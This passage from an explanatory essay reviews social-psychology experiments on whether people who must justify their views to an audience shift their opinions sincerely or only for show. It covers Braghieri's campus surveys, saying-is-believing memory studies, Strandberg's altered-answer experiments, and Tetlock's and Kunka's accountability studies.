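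Students in the public group answered 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that others at the university had rated as more socially acceptable, a modest shift. Students who called themselves moderate or conservative shifted significantly more than those who called themselves liberal, so the gap between their answers was one and a half times as large in private as in public. When students explained in writing whether it is acceptable to disrupt a controversial speaker's talk, those in the public group more often argued that it is and less often mentioned freedom of speech.

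Braghieri also compared the answers with something students had done. According to his plan for the experiment, students first decided how much they would share with Athlete Ally, which campaigns for gay and transgender people in sport, if they won $100 in a draw. They knew that he would carry out the decision if they won. He assigned them to the public or private group only afterwards. Private answers predicted such choices, and students' backgrounds, better than public answers did. He measured the difference with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, which was 25 to 50 per cent lower in the public group. Braghieri (2024) later published a revised version in the *American Economic Review*, and Orlando, in *Political opinions under pressure*, gives its figure as 30 to 50 per cent.

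In Braghieri's model, public answers lose information when people care about their image to different degrees, because a listener can't tell how much to adjust each person's answer. If every student instead added two points in public, a listener could subtract two and recover the truth. In a companion experiment, Braghieri paid students for accurate guesses about the results. They guessed the average shift fairly well but were wrong about who shifted. Most didn't realize that shifts differed mainly by political outlook, and many thought white and male students had shifted most. As a result, they greatly overestimated how much a public statement revealed about the speaker's politics.

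Different people answered in public and in private, so answering in one condition can't have affected answers in the other. But the private group expected no audience at all, so the shift of 0.24, like the 0.43 among Tetlock's students, includes any real change of mind in the public group as well as any change only in what people said. The money decision can't separate the two. Students made it before they knew who would see their ratings, so either a sincere change of mind afterwards or pretence would weaken the link between the decision and the ratings. Pretence is the more likely explanation, because students had little time to persuade themselves of anything while filling in an online survey.

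Between 2023 and 2025, Romm and Waldman held 1,452 confidential interviews with undergraduates at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. In these interviews, 88 per cent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than their own in order to succeed socially or academically, according to The College Fix's *88 percent of students pretend to have progressive views*. More than 80 per cent said they had handed in coursework that misrepresented their views to suit a professor, according to figures that Stewart-Williams quotes in *In Case You Missed It…*.

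These numbers are much more dramatic than Braghieri's, but they are much weaker evidence. Interviewers asked students whether they had *ever* pretended, so a single polite evasion counts the same as four years of pretending. They also asked about pretence in only one direction. The study had no comparison group, and the interviewers themselves raised the subject of pretending. If students shade their answers for an audience, some may have done so in these interviews.

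### Why a gap does not reveal the motive

Wood argues that these comparisons don't reveal people's motives. The argument begins with research on persuasion, where people who want to be right often take shortcuts. They may sincerely accept a view because most people seem to hold it, think no further about it and return to their old view within days. Chen and colleagues, and Lundgren and Prislin, found that people who wanted to please a partner thought at length and kept the views they reached. If either motive can lead to lasting or temporary change, we can't identify the motive from whether the change lasts.

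Wood also questions treating the private answer as the true one. Politeness can distort what people say in public, but an audience can also make them take more care. Cowan and Hodge (1996) found that people gave especially thoughtful, reasoned answers in public when the setting made them feel accountable. Lambert and colleagues (1996) argued that people who expect a public discussion concentrate on their own attitudes and strengthen them, and found that attitudes guided thought and action more in public than in private. Suppose the student thinks about executions for ten minutes because she will have to defend her rating, and later answers an anonymous form while distracted. Her two answers may well differ, and the public one would be the better record of what she thinks.

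A gap between public and private answers also does not always mean that one of them is insincere. Wood describes preliminary, unpublished data that she and Matz collected on students' attitudes to welfare programmes. Students favoured welfare more than usual when they had their religious identity in mind, and less than usual when they had their conservative identity in mind. The shifts were strongest among students who defined themselves partly by their membership of the group. A student like this who praises welfare at church and criticises it at a party meeting may be saying what she thinks both times. Kelman's listeners who heard the attractive speaker seem to have been in much the same position.

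These comparisons can still show that being seen changes people's answers, if an experimenter randomly assigns people to public and private groups and their answers differ. Braghieri's experiment is evidence of this effect. But the difference doesn't show whether the people who were seen were hiding their views, taking more care or drawing on a different part of what they believe. Finding no difference is even harder to interpret, especially in a re-test, where carry-over from the first answer can be enough to make the second one the same.

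### How a public answer becomes a private one

A student's public and private answers may match for several reasons. The simplest is that she remembers her first rating and repeats it without reconsidering the arguments, in which case the match is little evidence of what she believes. Or she may reconsider them and find mostly arguments for her partner's view, because those were the ones she had looked for. In that case she has been persuaded, though by a one-sided sample of the evidence.

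People also draw conclusions from what they hear themselves say. After the student tells a partner that executions are sometimes fair, she may decide that she must think so, or she may change her view to relieve the discomfort of having said something she doesn't believe, which psychologists call dissonance. This usually happens only when people feel that they chose their words, but it doesn't require an audience. In research by Harmon-Jones and colleagues (1996), people who freely took a position against their own attitudes, in private and without consequences, still moved towards the position they had expressed. Maio and Olson (1998) found that even when people have little choice, stating an attitude can make it come to mind more easily, so that it can affect later judgments on seemingly unrelated matters.

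A third possibility is that people forget where an idea came from. Wood cites work by Betz and colleagues (1996) in which people who had seen others' judgments could later recall them without recognising the source. Under some conditions, they adopted those judgments as their own. The confessions in Kassin and Kiechel's typing experiment, with their invented details, look like an extreme case of this.

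She may also change her mind about what the question means. Asch argued in 1940 that influence mostly works this way, by changing what people think they are judging. Wood and colleagues told college students that their attitudes matched those of the Ku Klux Klan. The students reinterpreted the issue so that it no longer seemed to be about race, which let them move their attitudes away from the Klan's. The student might likewise come to hear "the death penalty" as a question about mass murderers, where before she had pictured a man with a bad lawyer. Her private rating would then change even if her view of each case stayed the same.

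Carry-over from a public answer to a private one can be anything from plain repetition to a real change of belief. Adding a group who answer only in private would show whether the public answer affected the private one, but not whether it did so through belief or habit.

### Whether the experimenter is an audience too

An experimenter sees almost every private answer. In some of the conformity experiments that Bond and Smith count as hidden, participants knew that only the experimenter would see what they had written. People may want a researcher to think well of them even if she just collects their forms and doesn't ask for reasons. She isn't an audience in the strict sense, because they don't have to justify their answers to her.

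Embarrassment can distort the results of a re-test when the experimenter can compare each person's two forms. A student who returns to her old opinion reveals that she altered her first answer, so she may repeat that answer instead. Anonymous forms would spare her the embarrassment, but the researcher couldn't match each person's two answers, which was the main advantage of asking the same people twice. Code numbers allow matching without names, but they only solve the problem if participants trust them.

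When separate groups answer publicly and privately, the same experimenter reads everyone's answers. The experimenter's influence cancels out of the comparison if it is equal in both groups, but not if people assume that the experimenter agrees with the audience. Students at Santa Barbara could easily have assumed that university researchers hold the views that are acceptable on campus. If so, some students in Braghieri's private group also adjusted their answers to fit those views, and the true gap is wider than 0.24.

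Braghieri addressed this in a later experiment at the University of California, San Diego, which he registered as *PC 3* (2023). He told the private group that about 200 fellow students would see combined results, but that nobody, "not even the research team", would match individual answers to people. This is about as private as a questionnaire can be if someone is going to read it. But students still have to believe the promise, and those who care how their campus looks may adjust their answers even if others will see only an average.

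How much privacy an experiment needs therefore depends on whom people are trying to please. The student with the conservative partner doesn't know what the experimenter thinks about executions, so a form that only the experimenter reads is a fair test of whether she was humouring her partner. The same form is a poorer test of students' views on trigger warnings, because they can guess what the experimenter would like to hear.

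## Experiments that ask again after a delay

When a student expects to discuss the death penalty with a conservative, a private form may come too soon to show whether she has changed her mind, because she still remembers her public rating and is preparing for the conversation. A week later, she has nobody to please and has probably forgotten which number she circled. If her rating is still closer to the conservative's view than the ratings of students who never expected a conversation, she most likely changed her mind.

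An opinion that lasts through a delay is stronger evidence of belief than a lost opinion is of pretence, because people also lose opinions they sincerely held, as Kelman's students seem to have done after hearing the attractive speaker.

### Describing a man to someone who likes him

In an experiment published in 1978, Higgins and Rholes tested how describing something to an audience affects people's own views. Participants read a short essay about a man called Donald, whose behaviour could seem good or bad. For instance, he almost never changed his mind, which a reader could see as persistent or stubborn. Participants then wrote a description of Donald, without naming him, for a listener who knew him and would try to identify him. Those who had learned that the listener liked Donald wrote kinder descriptions than those who had learned that the listener disliked him.

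Later, the participants tried to write down what the essay had said. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, report that participants' memories were biased in the same direction as their descriptions, even when the researchers waited two weeks before first asking them to recall the essay. Participants who knew the listener's opinion and expected to write a description, but never wrote one, did not show this bias.

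That last group resembles people who expect a discussion that the experimenter then cancels. They knew what the listener thought and read the essay expecting to address that listener, but this did not affect their memory. The result is some of the best evidence that people can first adjust what they say to suit a listener and then come to believe it. It counts against the idea that preparing for an audience is enough to persuade people, at least when they are only preparing a short description of a stranger.

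Researchers ask for recall because it gives people less chance to be polite or consistent than a rating does. A participant can simply repeat that Donald is stubborn, but she has no obvious reason to misquote an essay when told to reproduce its exact words. Still, she may fill gaps in her memory with phrases from her own description, which would be another form of carry-over. Recall is also indirect evidence of what she thinks of Donald. A 1990 experiment by Sedikides provides more direct evidence, because participants' private impressions of the man also followed the listener's attitude.

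Knowing the listener's opinion might also have slanted how people read the essay. Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* with 37 people who learned the listener's opinion only after reading. Their recall still leaned towards that opinion (d = 1.24), so the effect doesn't require slanted reading.

Other laboratories have reproduced the effect. Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, found it in China, where both descriptions and recall followed the listener's attitude. The slant was stronger online when the listener disliked the man and stronger face to face when the listener liked him. Yin and Liu also point out that in nearly all such experiments, people pass on written information to a listener who doesn't exist.

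### When people don't come to believe their description

If writing a slanted description were enough to change the writer's memory, the reason for the slant wouldn't matter. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll tested something close to this with 65 students in Cologne. About ten minutes after the students wrote their descriptions, the experimenter told some that the listener had identified the man and others that the listener had failed. Two coders who didn't know which result each student had heard then rated the students' recall from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

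Among students who heard that the listener had succeeded, recall averaged 0.84 if the listener liked the man and −0.63 if not. Among those who heard that the listener had failed, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups had slanted their descriptions by similar amounts before hearing the news. The students who heard of a failure therefore seem to have stopped relying on their own descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions had not simply replaced their memory of the essay.

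In experiments published in 2008, Echterhoff and colleagues varied people's reasons for slanting the description. They offered some participants money for matching the listener's attitude and told others to exaggerate for fun. *Shared Reality* (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021) gives the average ratings. In each cell, the first number is for a listener who liked the man and the second is for one who disliked him.

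| Reason for slanting the description | Description | Later recall |
|---|---|---|
| No special reason | 1.60 / −0.50 | 1.06 / 0.13 |
| Money | 2.60 / −1.60 | 0.29 / 0.30 |
| Entertainment | 3.80 / −4.60 | 0.68 / 0.66 |

People who exaggerated for fun slanted their descriptions four times as much as people with no special reason to exaggerate, but this had no effect on what they remembered. Someone who looked only at the descriptions would have expected their memories to change.

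The effect on memory also depends on the listener. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) describe experiments in which German students slanted their descriptions as much for a Turkish listener as for a German one, but their memory shifted to match only when the listener was German. In another experiment, students described an employee either to a fellow temporary worker or to a member of the company's board. They adapted their descriptions to both, but their memory shifted only when the listener was the temporary worker, although the board member knew more about judging employees. This result is directly relevant to accountability because people often have to answer to someone above them. It also fits what Kelman found with the powerful speaker.

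Higgins and Echterhoff explain these results with a theory of shared reality. They think people adapt a description partly to connect with the listener and partly to work out what an ambiguous person is like. People then treat the shared description as the truth if they trust the listener's judgment and think the listener has understood them, but not if they adapted it for money, out of politeness or because someone told them to. In line with this, participants reported more trust in the listener's view in the conditions where their memory shifted. Uncertainty also seems to matter. Kopietz and colleagues told some participants that they were bad at judging people, and only these participants adapted their descriptions and then remembered the man accordingly.

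Older theories can also explain part of this. Dissonance theory predicts that a person who knows she exaggerated for money has no need to adjust her beliefs to fit her words. Higgins and colleagues reply that speaking to an outsider should cause more discomfort than speaking to a member of one's own group, and so should change memory more, but it changed memory less. This reply isn't decisive, because they also say that people adapt to outsiders largely out of politeness, which, like money, is an external reason for saying something.

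Participants' recall shifted even when they never wrote a description, if their audience was three people who agreed with one another. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins report that three Turkish listeners who agreed with one another also affected German participants' memory, although a single Turkish listener usually did not. Both results fit the theory, because agreement among several people is a reason to trust them. They also make the effect look more like ordinary persuasion by people who seem knowledgeable than a consequence of speaking.

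In 2002, however, Todorov told some participants to match their description to the listener's attitude. This didn't affect their later impressions of the man, but their memory still shifted. Echterhoff and colleagues gave a similar instruction in 2008 and found no shift in memory. One instruction may have been blunter than the other, but the conflicting results make it less certain that people can always set aside something they were asked to say.

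These experiments also have an important weakness, because many of them waited only about ten minutes before asking for recall. They show which descriptions affect memory soon afterwards. The two-week result from 1978 came from people with no special reason to slant what they wrote, so we can't assume that the effect of money would be the same after two weeks. In research on persuasion, a message sometimes gains influence over time because people remember it after forgetting why they had discounted it. Someone who exaggerated for money could likewise remember the exaggeration and forget the payment.

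### Opinions about faces and memories of a film

Other experiments leave out the description and tell people what a group thinks. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), Huang, Kendrick and Yu asked Chinese students to rate the attractiveness of women's faces. The students rated 280 faces on an eight-point scale, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*. After each rating, they saw what they believed was the average rating from 200 other students. This average matched their own rating a quarter of the time and was otherwise one to three points higher or lower. They rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months.

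Students who returned after one or three days had moved towards the group's ratings, but those who returned after a week or three months showed no sign of this. Huang and colleagues concluded that the group had briefly changed the students' private opinions. This seems right, because a student who has rated 280 faces is unlikely to remember each number well enough to repeat it, and has little to gain by pretending to agree with an average. The researchers also allowed for the fact that a student who rates a face unusually high will tend to rate it lower next time, whatever the group thinks.

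If so, the experiment is a clear example of a sincere change that fades within a week. But the three-day limit is probably not a general rule. *The neuroscience of social conformity* (2015), a review, mentions a study in which a brain response to disagreeing with a group predicted changes in people's preferences several months later.

Changes to people's memories of events can be harder to undo. Edelson and colleagues (2011), in *Following the Crowd*, showed people a film and tested their memory of it a few days later. In a second test, they showed them false answers that supposedly came from others who had watched the film with them. People went along with about 70 per cent of the false answers. A week later, the researchers told them that those answers had been random and tested them again. People corrected about 60 per cent of their errors and kept the other 40 per cent.

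This is a demanding test because the explanation removed two reasons for giving the wrong answer. Participants no longer had a group to agree with, and they knew that the group's supposed answers gave no information about the film. Those who had only been going along with the others could now answer from memory. Some of the remaining errors presumably came from altered memories, though others could have come from repetition or forgetting.

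*Social Conformity in Autism* (2018), a later experiment with a similar design, helps separate the influence of other people from the effect of seeing a wrong answer. Some false answers came from people and others supposedly came from a computer. Among non-autistic participants, errors persisted on 27.0 per cent of the questions with false answers from people and 19.2 per cent of those with false answers from a computer. The difference is statistically significant, but most of the lasting errors would apparently have occurred without social pressure. The figures for autistic participants were similar (28.1 and 22.5 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance.

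### Giving reasons for an answer one never gave

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) studied how justifying an opinion affects it. Students at Lund University in Sweden used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political proposals, such as returning schools to national control, on a scale from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four answers with each student. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so that a student who had opposed a proposal now appeared to support it.

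The researchers asked half the students only to read out each answer and confirm it. The other half also had to explain why they held that view. Students could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They accepted the rest as their own, and those asked to explain gave reasons for opinions they had never expressed. All the students rated the proposals again on paper within minutes, and once more about a week later.

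In two experiments with 372 students in total, students who accepted an answer the tablet had altered and only confirmed it moved about 20 points towards it at first. A week later they were still about 10 points from their original position. Students who also gave reasons moved about 30 points and were still about 20 points away after a week. (These figures are calculated from the published estimates.) Answers that students had corrected hardly moved, and neither did answers the tablet had left alone. After a week, students were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original opinion in 41 per cent of the accepted cases in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second.

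The group that gave reasons therefore shifted more, but its shift did not clearly fade more slowly, since both groups lost about 10 points over the week. The amount of explaining didn't seem to matter. In the second experiment, students who spoke for longer about an altered answer they had accepted did not shift more than those who spoke briefly.

The comparison between the two groups is also uncertain because students who had to give reasons corrected more of the altered answers (about 54 per cent, against 45 per cent). The answers they accepted may therefore have been the ones they cared about least and could most easily change. Across all the altered answers, corrected or not, the group that gave reasons moved only about three points further in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. However, students' initial confidence in an answer did not predict how far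 it later moved, which makes this kind of selection less of a concern. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of misinformation research covering 6,878 people, similarly found that false beliefs survived correction better when people had come up with reasons for them.

These shifts are unlikely to be attempts to please an audience, because the experimenter gave no opinion on the proposals and, beyond asking why, avoided discussing the students' reasons. Students might have wanted to look consistent in front of the same researchers a week later, but if that were their only aim, they would presumably have tried to repeat the rating they had confirmed. On average, they ended up between that rating and their original answer. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people work out their opinions partly from what they think they said before. They also acknowledge that giving reasons to the experimenter may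 have acted as a public commitment, a possibility their design could not rule out.

### Which of these people were accountable

Most of these experiments gave people an audience or a norm without asking them to justify anything.

| Experiment | Whose view people knew | Whether they had to give reasons | Last test | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and Rholes | A listener's | No, only a description | Two weeks | Slanted recall |
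| Huang and colleagues | The average of a group | No | Three months | No shift from seven days on |
| Edelson and colleagues | Fellow viewers' | No | A week after the false answers | About 40 per cent of the errors |
| Strandberg and colleagues, answers confirmed | Nobody's | No | A week | About 10 points |
| Strandberg and colleagues, answers explained | Nobody's | Yes, to the experimenter | A week | About 20 points |

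The students who explained their answers came closest to being accountable, but they had already given their opinions and didn't know what the experimenter thought. Higgins and Rholes's participants knew what their listener thought but only had to help the listener identify someone. Huang and colleagues gave people a norm but nobody to answer to. None of these researchers told people to justify an opinion to someone whose view they knew and then asked for their opinion again a week later, which the student's case requires.

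### Why some shifts fade and others last

Shared reality theory accounts for most of the experiments with descriptions, but Strandberg's students had no listener whose view they could share. A broader version of the theory would cover them too. In this version, people keep a new view while they think it reflects the facts or their own judgment, and drop it when they can see another reason for having expressed it. Money and instructions supply such a reason, and so does noticing that a tablet shows the wrong answer. Students who accepted an altered answer thought it was their own, so they had no reason to doubt it.

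Two results don't fit even this version. Edelson's participants learned that the group's answers were random and still kept many of the errors. Perhaps they no longer had an accurate memory, whereas people who had read about Donald ten minutes earlier could still remember the essay. Nobody gave Huang's students a reason to distrust the group's ratings, yet the effect had disappeared within a week.

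A second condition might be that people remember the new view well. A description of Donald in one's own words is easier to remember than one number for each of 280 faces. Strandberg and colleagues mention an experiment by Taya and colleagues (2014) that fits this idea. People received false feedback about which faces they had chosen, and their preferences shifted at first, but the shift was no longer there a week later. So even a view that people think is their own may not last if it concerns a face they saw briefly.

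But effort alone does not explain how long a view lasts, because the students who gave reasons did not lose less of their shift over the week than those who only confirmed their answers. The subject may matter more. An opinion about schools connects with many other opinions, and Strandberg and colleagues suspect that these connections, along with friends, family and the news, pulled students back towards their old position. The same connections might support a new opinion if it fitted the person's other beliefs.

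The strength of the original opinion should matter too. Participants in the description experiments had never heard of Donald, so they had no opinion of him to defend. Strandberg's students did have opinions, and they mostly corrected answers they had been more confident about. A student who has thought about the death penalty for years is probably harder to persuade permanently than someone reading about a stranger, even if she adjusts her rating just as much on the day.

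Whether the student's shift lasts would also depend on why she wants to please her partner. Politeness was found to leave memory unchanged, yet the shifts of Chen's agreeable participants lasted, perhaps because wanting to get on with someone can include wanting to really agree with them. If the theory is right, her shift is more likely to last when she likes the conservative and respects his judgment than when she only wants to avoid an argument. An experimenter could test this by varying how much students trust their partner and asking them about the death penalty again after ten minutes, a week and a month.

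## Experiments that record thoughts before or after people commit themselves

If the student talked herself into a more conservative view while preparing for her partner, the notes she makes before giving her rating should contain more conservative arguments than they otherwise would. She should also shift less if she has to answer before she has had time to think. An experimenter can test both predictions by asking some people to write down their thoughts before giving an opinion and others to do so afterward.

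In *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (Tetlock, 1983), people wrote down more complex thoughts when they didn't know their audience's views. Kunka (1985) describes the procedure in *Sociopolitical Orientation and Self-Presentation in the Measurement of Moral Judgment*. Participants wrote down their thoughts on three social issues and then filled in an attitude questionnaire. Those who expected to justify their answers to someone knew that this person would see the questionnaire but not the notes. When they knew the person was liberal or conservative, their questionnaire answers moved towards that side considerably more than their notes did. Kunka reads this as a sign of impression management.

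It is not a very clear sign, because a rating and a count of thoughts measure different things. One good argument can move a person two points on a scale while adding only one thought to her list. Everyone also wrote before answering, so the experiment could not show whether writing made a difference.

### Thinking first or answering first

In their 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They randomly assigned people to eight groups of about 40. Some people expected no conversation, while others expected to justify their opinions to a fellow student who was consistently liberal, consistently conservative, or of unknown views. In each of these four conditions, half of the people had five minutes to list their thoughts and feelings about each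 issue before rating it. The other half gave their ratings first and listed their thoughts afterwards.

The experimenter promised everyone that the lists would be confidential and untraceable. Researchers at another institution would analyse them, and participants marked the pages with a five-digit number of their own choosing. People who expected a conversation were also told that their partner would receive their ratings and that the discussion would focus on those ratings. Each of these people therefore produced a confidential list and a public set of ratings.

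The table gives averages across the four issues. Attitudes are rated from 1 to 7, with 7 the most liberal, and thoughts are counted per issue.

| Order of tasks | Expected partner | Attitude | Liberal thoughts | Conservative thoughts | Integrative complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | None | 4.80 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Thoughts first | Unknown views | 4.68 | 1.64 | 0.89 | 2.05 |
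| Thoughts first | Liberal | 5.49 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 1.66 |
| Thoughts first | Conservative | 4.37 | 1.49 | 0.93 | 1.76 |
| Attitudes first | None | 4.64 | 2.26 | 0.71 | 1.64 |
| Attitudes first | Unknown views | 4.50 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Attitudes first | Liberal | 4.71 | 2.02 | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| Attitudes first | Conservative | 4.67 | 2.28 | 0.61 | 1.47 |

Among people who listed their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal partner and those expecting a conservative one differed by 1.12 points, compared with 0.04 among people who gave their ratings first. The shift towards the liberal partner (d of about 0.76, calculated from the published statistics) was somewhat larger than the shift towards the conservative one. Tetlock and colleagues suspected that the students' own politics limited movement to the right, since the students listed 2.7 times as many liberal thoughts as conservative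 ones.

The students shifted further toward their partner's views when they had five minutes to think first, which surprised the researchers. If people agree with a known audience out of habit, to save effort, they should shift just as much without that time. Imagining their partner's arguments first would explain the larger shift. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that these students had tried to understand their partner's politics and had worked that perspective into their own view.

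Because the researchers assigned the order at random, it is fairly safe to say that the order caused the difference, but it is much less certain that sincere thinking was the reason.

### What the lists can show

The confidential lists leaned the same way as the public ratings. Among people who listed their thoughts first, those with no partner gave 0.97 more liberal than conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 1.51 for those expecting a liberal partner and 0.56 for those expecting a conservative one. Politeness to the partner probably doesn't explain this, because the partner was not going to read the lists.

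Tetlock and colleagues then used analysis of covariance to estimate how much of the shift in ratings the listed thoughts could account for. This method estimates how far the groups' ratings would still differ if everyone had listed the same numbers of liberal and conservative thoughts. For example, if each extra conservative thought typically went with a rating half a point more conservative, and students facing the conservative partner listed 0.4 more such thoughts than students with no partner, the method would attribute 0.2 points of their shift to the thoughts. In the actual data, adjusting for the thoughts made the shifts smaller, but they remained statistically significant. The order of tasks no longer had a significant effect on the shift. Lundgren and Prislin's statistical analysis similarly linked people's attitudes to their thoughts.

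This result is consistent with thoughts producing the ratings, but it would also appear if the ratings shaped the thoughts. A student might decide on a fairly conservative rating as soon as she hears about her partner, then list thoughts that support it. The lists and ratings would be just as closely correlated, and controlling for the lists would reduce the shift in ratings just as much.

In this experiment, the correlation between thoughts and ratings reveals little about which came first. The correlation between liberal thoughts and liberal attitudes was 0.60 among people who wrote down their thoughts before rating. It was 0.74 among people who gave their ratings first, even though their thoughts came too late to influence those ratings. The analysis of covariance used data from both groups, so part of the correlation it relied on cannot be due to thoughts influencing ratings.

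The shift that remained after the adjustment is just as ambiguous. People may have put it on for their partner. But a count of thoughts treats a decisive argument and a passing remark as equal, and it misses anything people thought but did not write down, so it would probably have left some of the shift unexplained even if thinking had produced all of it.

### Notes for an argument

The students may also have used the lists to rehearse. A student who expects to defend her opinions on tape has good reason to spend the five minutes planning what to say, so a conservative point on her list might be one she believes, one she is willing to concede or one she will need to answer.

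The complexity scores measure how people organised their thoughts. One participant, whose text scored 5, wrote that people judge the death penalty differently depending on whether they side with victims, who want revenge, or with criminals, who want leniency. The participant supported execution only for especially vicious crimes, and only when guilt was beyond doubt. The text scored this high because the participant used the conflict between the two perspectives to reach a qualified conclusion.

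Nobody received a 7, and the highest average was only 2.05, for people who wrote before giving their ratings and didn't know their partner's views. That was still clearly above the 1.56 average of people who expected no conversation. Accountability seemed to have the opposite effect on people who had already given their ratings. They wrote simpler lists if they expected a partner of any kind, whereas the order made little difference to complexity for people with no partner. Giving an opinion apparently made people more one-sided only if they also expected to defend it.

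Tetlock and colleagues describe the thinking people do after committing themselves as self-defence, and the thinking they do beforehand as an attempt to see the other side. But the confidentiality promise and the expected conversation were the same whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after answering. If people who had already answered used the page to collect arguments for their side, people who had not yet answered may also have been preparing for the conversation, by looking for a position they could comfortably defend. This also fits the finding that people think in more complex ways when they don't know their partner's views, since they have to prepare for an attack that may come from either side.

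Writing can also be more complex than the thinking behind it. In the interview with Julie Beck, which Government Executive (2017) also carried, Tetlock explained that presidents' speeches score higher if they contain many qualifiers such as "however" and "although". A writer can add these without thinking any harder. People in this experiment had little reason to do so on a page their partner would never read, so their scores are more believable than scores from a speech would be, though they still measure only what people wrote.

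People who rehearse what to say may also change their minds. A student who spends five minutes looking for conservative points she can live with may find that she agrees with some of them, as predicted by the account that people persuade themselves while preparing. The lists can show that she had these points in mind when she gave her rating, but not whether she believed them.

### Time to think or time to worry

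People who wrote first also had more time between hearing about their partner and giving their ratings. They could use it to imagine the partner's arguments, or to picture an awkward conversation and decide to avoid it. Either would make them shift more than people who answered almost at once.

The awkward conversation is a plausible reason, because people who expected a partner did feel uneasy. On a seven-point scale, their nervousness averaged 4.30, against 3.11 for people with no partner. They also reported having more fun (3.93 against 3.15). Neither feeling depended on the order of the tasks, but everyone reported their feelings at the end, after writing their lists. People who rated first may have been calmer when they gave their ratings, so they did not necessarily resist the same pressure.

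On the other hand, people hardly needed five minutes to work out what their partner would like to hear, because the experimenter had told them where the partner stood on all four issues. Anyone who only wanted to please could have done so immediately. This is the best argument for Tetlock and colleagues' conclusion. An experimenter could test that conclusion by giving another group five minutes of arithmetic between the announcement and the ratings. If their ratings shifted as much as those of people who had written down their thoughts, thinking about the issues would not explain the shift.

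The forewarning experiments came close to this test, and they suggest the opposite, because distraction did not reduce the shift. But few of their participants expected to justify themselves to another student.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the 1989 experiment, with about 40 people in each group, could easily have missed a shift of around 0.3 points among those who rated first. That would be close to the average shift in the forewarning experiments. People may therefore agree a little by reflex and considerably more after preparing, and the experiment may have been large enough to detect only the second effect.

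If students shifted to look good, those who scored highest on social anxiety in personality tests should have shifted most, but Tetlock and colleagues found no such link. Kunka also found no relation between students' concern about making a good impression and his estimate of how far they had shifted. Both results are weak evidence, because correlations within small groups are unreliable.

The 1989 experiment also had no private ratings from people who expected a partner. If thinking had changed their minds, private ratings from people who had prepared for the conservative partner would also have been close to 4.37.

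### Giving oneself a lower grade

Participants in an experiment on self-flattery had no known opinion to agree with, which removes one difficulty. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, asked 77 students at the University of North Carolina to write a page on whether the United States should explore Mars and then grade their own essays. People tend to rate themselves generously, and the researchers tested whether having to justify a grade would make them less generous.

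After the students finished writing, the experimenter told 41 of them that they would spend ten minutes defending their grades to Chris Becker, a prize-winning doctoral student of logic and English composition in a nearby office. The other 36 learned that their grades would be anonymous and would go to researchers at another university. All the students then graded their own essays for qualities such as clarity and persuasiveness, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 1 (F) to 9 (A). Students who expected to meet Becker gave themselves 6.31 on average, a little above a B minus, while the others gave themselves 6.82, almost a B. The difference (d of about 0.45) only just reached statistical significance.

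The students had already written their essays, so accountability can only have changed how they judged them or what they were willing to say. Sedikides and colleagues ran three more experiments to find out why the grades fell. They found that it depended on whether the student could be identified, not on Becker's high status or on the contrast between a specific person and the vague group of researchers the other students had in mind. Identifiable students expected someone to evaluate them, and they concentrated on their own weaknesses.

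This explanation has elements of both sides of the debate. Caring about being identified is a sign of impression management, since an honest opinion of an essay should not depend on whether a name is attached to it. But concentrating on weaknesses sounds like a real reassessment and resembles the pre-emptive self-criticism in Tetlock's model. A student who worries about what Becker will say may reread her essay as Becker would, notice a weak paragraph and sincerely think less of her work. Or she may notice the paragraph and lower the grade only because a B minus is easier to defend than a B, or because she doesn't want to seem conceited.

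Sedikides and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate what people want others to think of them from what they want to think of themselves. A chapter published by the National Academies nevertheless lists the finding among the benefits of accountability, as a check on self-enhancement. Accountability did make these students grade themselves less favourably on paper. To learn whether it also changed their opinion of their essays, the researchers would have had to ask for another grade that Becker would never see.

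### Whether people notice their own shifts

Kunka's dissertation examined whether people know that they are shifting, another question these experiments left open. He adapted Tetlock's 1983 procedure for 135 students at Loyola University of Chicago. At the start of the session, he used a political questionnaire to sort them into conservatives, moderates and liberals, although even the conservatives and liberals were fairly moderate by national standards. The students wrote confidential thoughts about three moral dilemmas, including one about an escaped prisoner, and then answered questions on the issues they raised. Two-thirds of the students expected to justify their answers to a conservative or a liberal instructor.

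The table gives the average score of each group of 15 students on a scale from 0 to 28, where higher scores are more conservative.

| Students' politics at the start | No audience | Conservative instructor | Liberal instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 18.87 | 16.07 | 12.47 |
| Moderate | 13.40 | 13.13 | 13.33 |
| Liberal | 8.53 | 12.13 | 11.13 |

Conservatives and liberals both scored closer to the middle when they expected to answer to an instructor, even one who shared their politics. Kunka concluded that accountable people moderate their views instead of conforming, and suggested that Tetlock had missed this in 1983 because he didn't know people's initial views. But the evidence is thin. When Kunka compared accountable students with unaccountable ones of the same politics, only the difference for conservatives expecting a liberal instructor was statistically significant. The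 overall pattern also depends heavily on the scores of 15 unaccountable conservatives and 15 unaccountable liberals.

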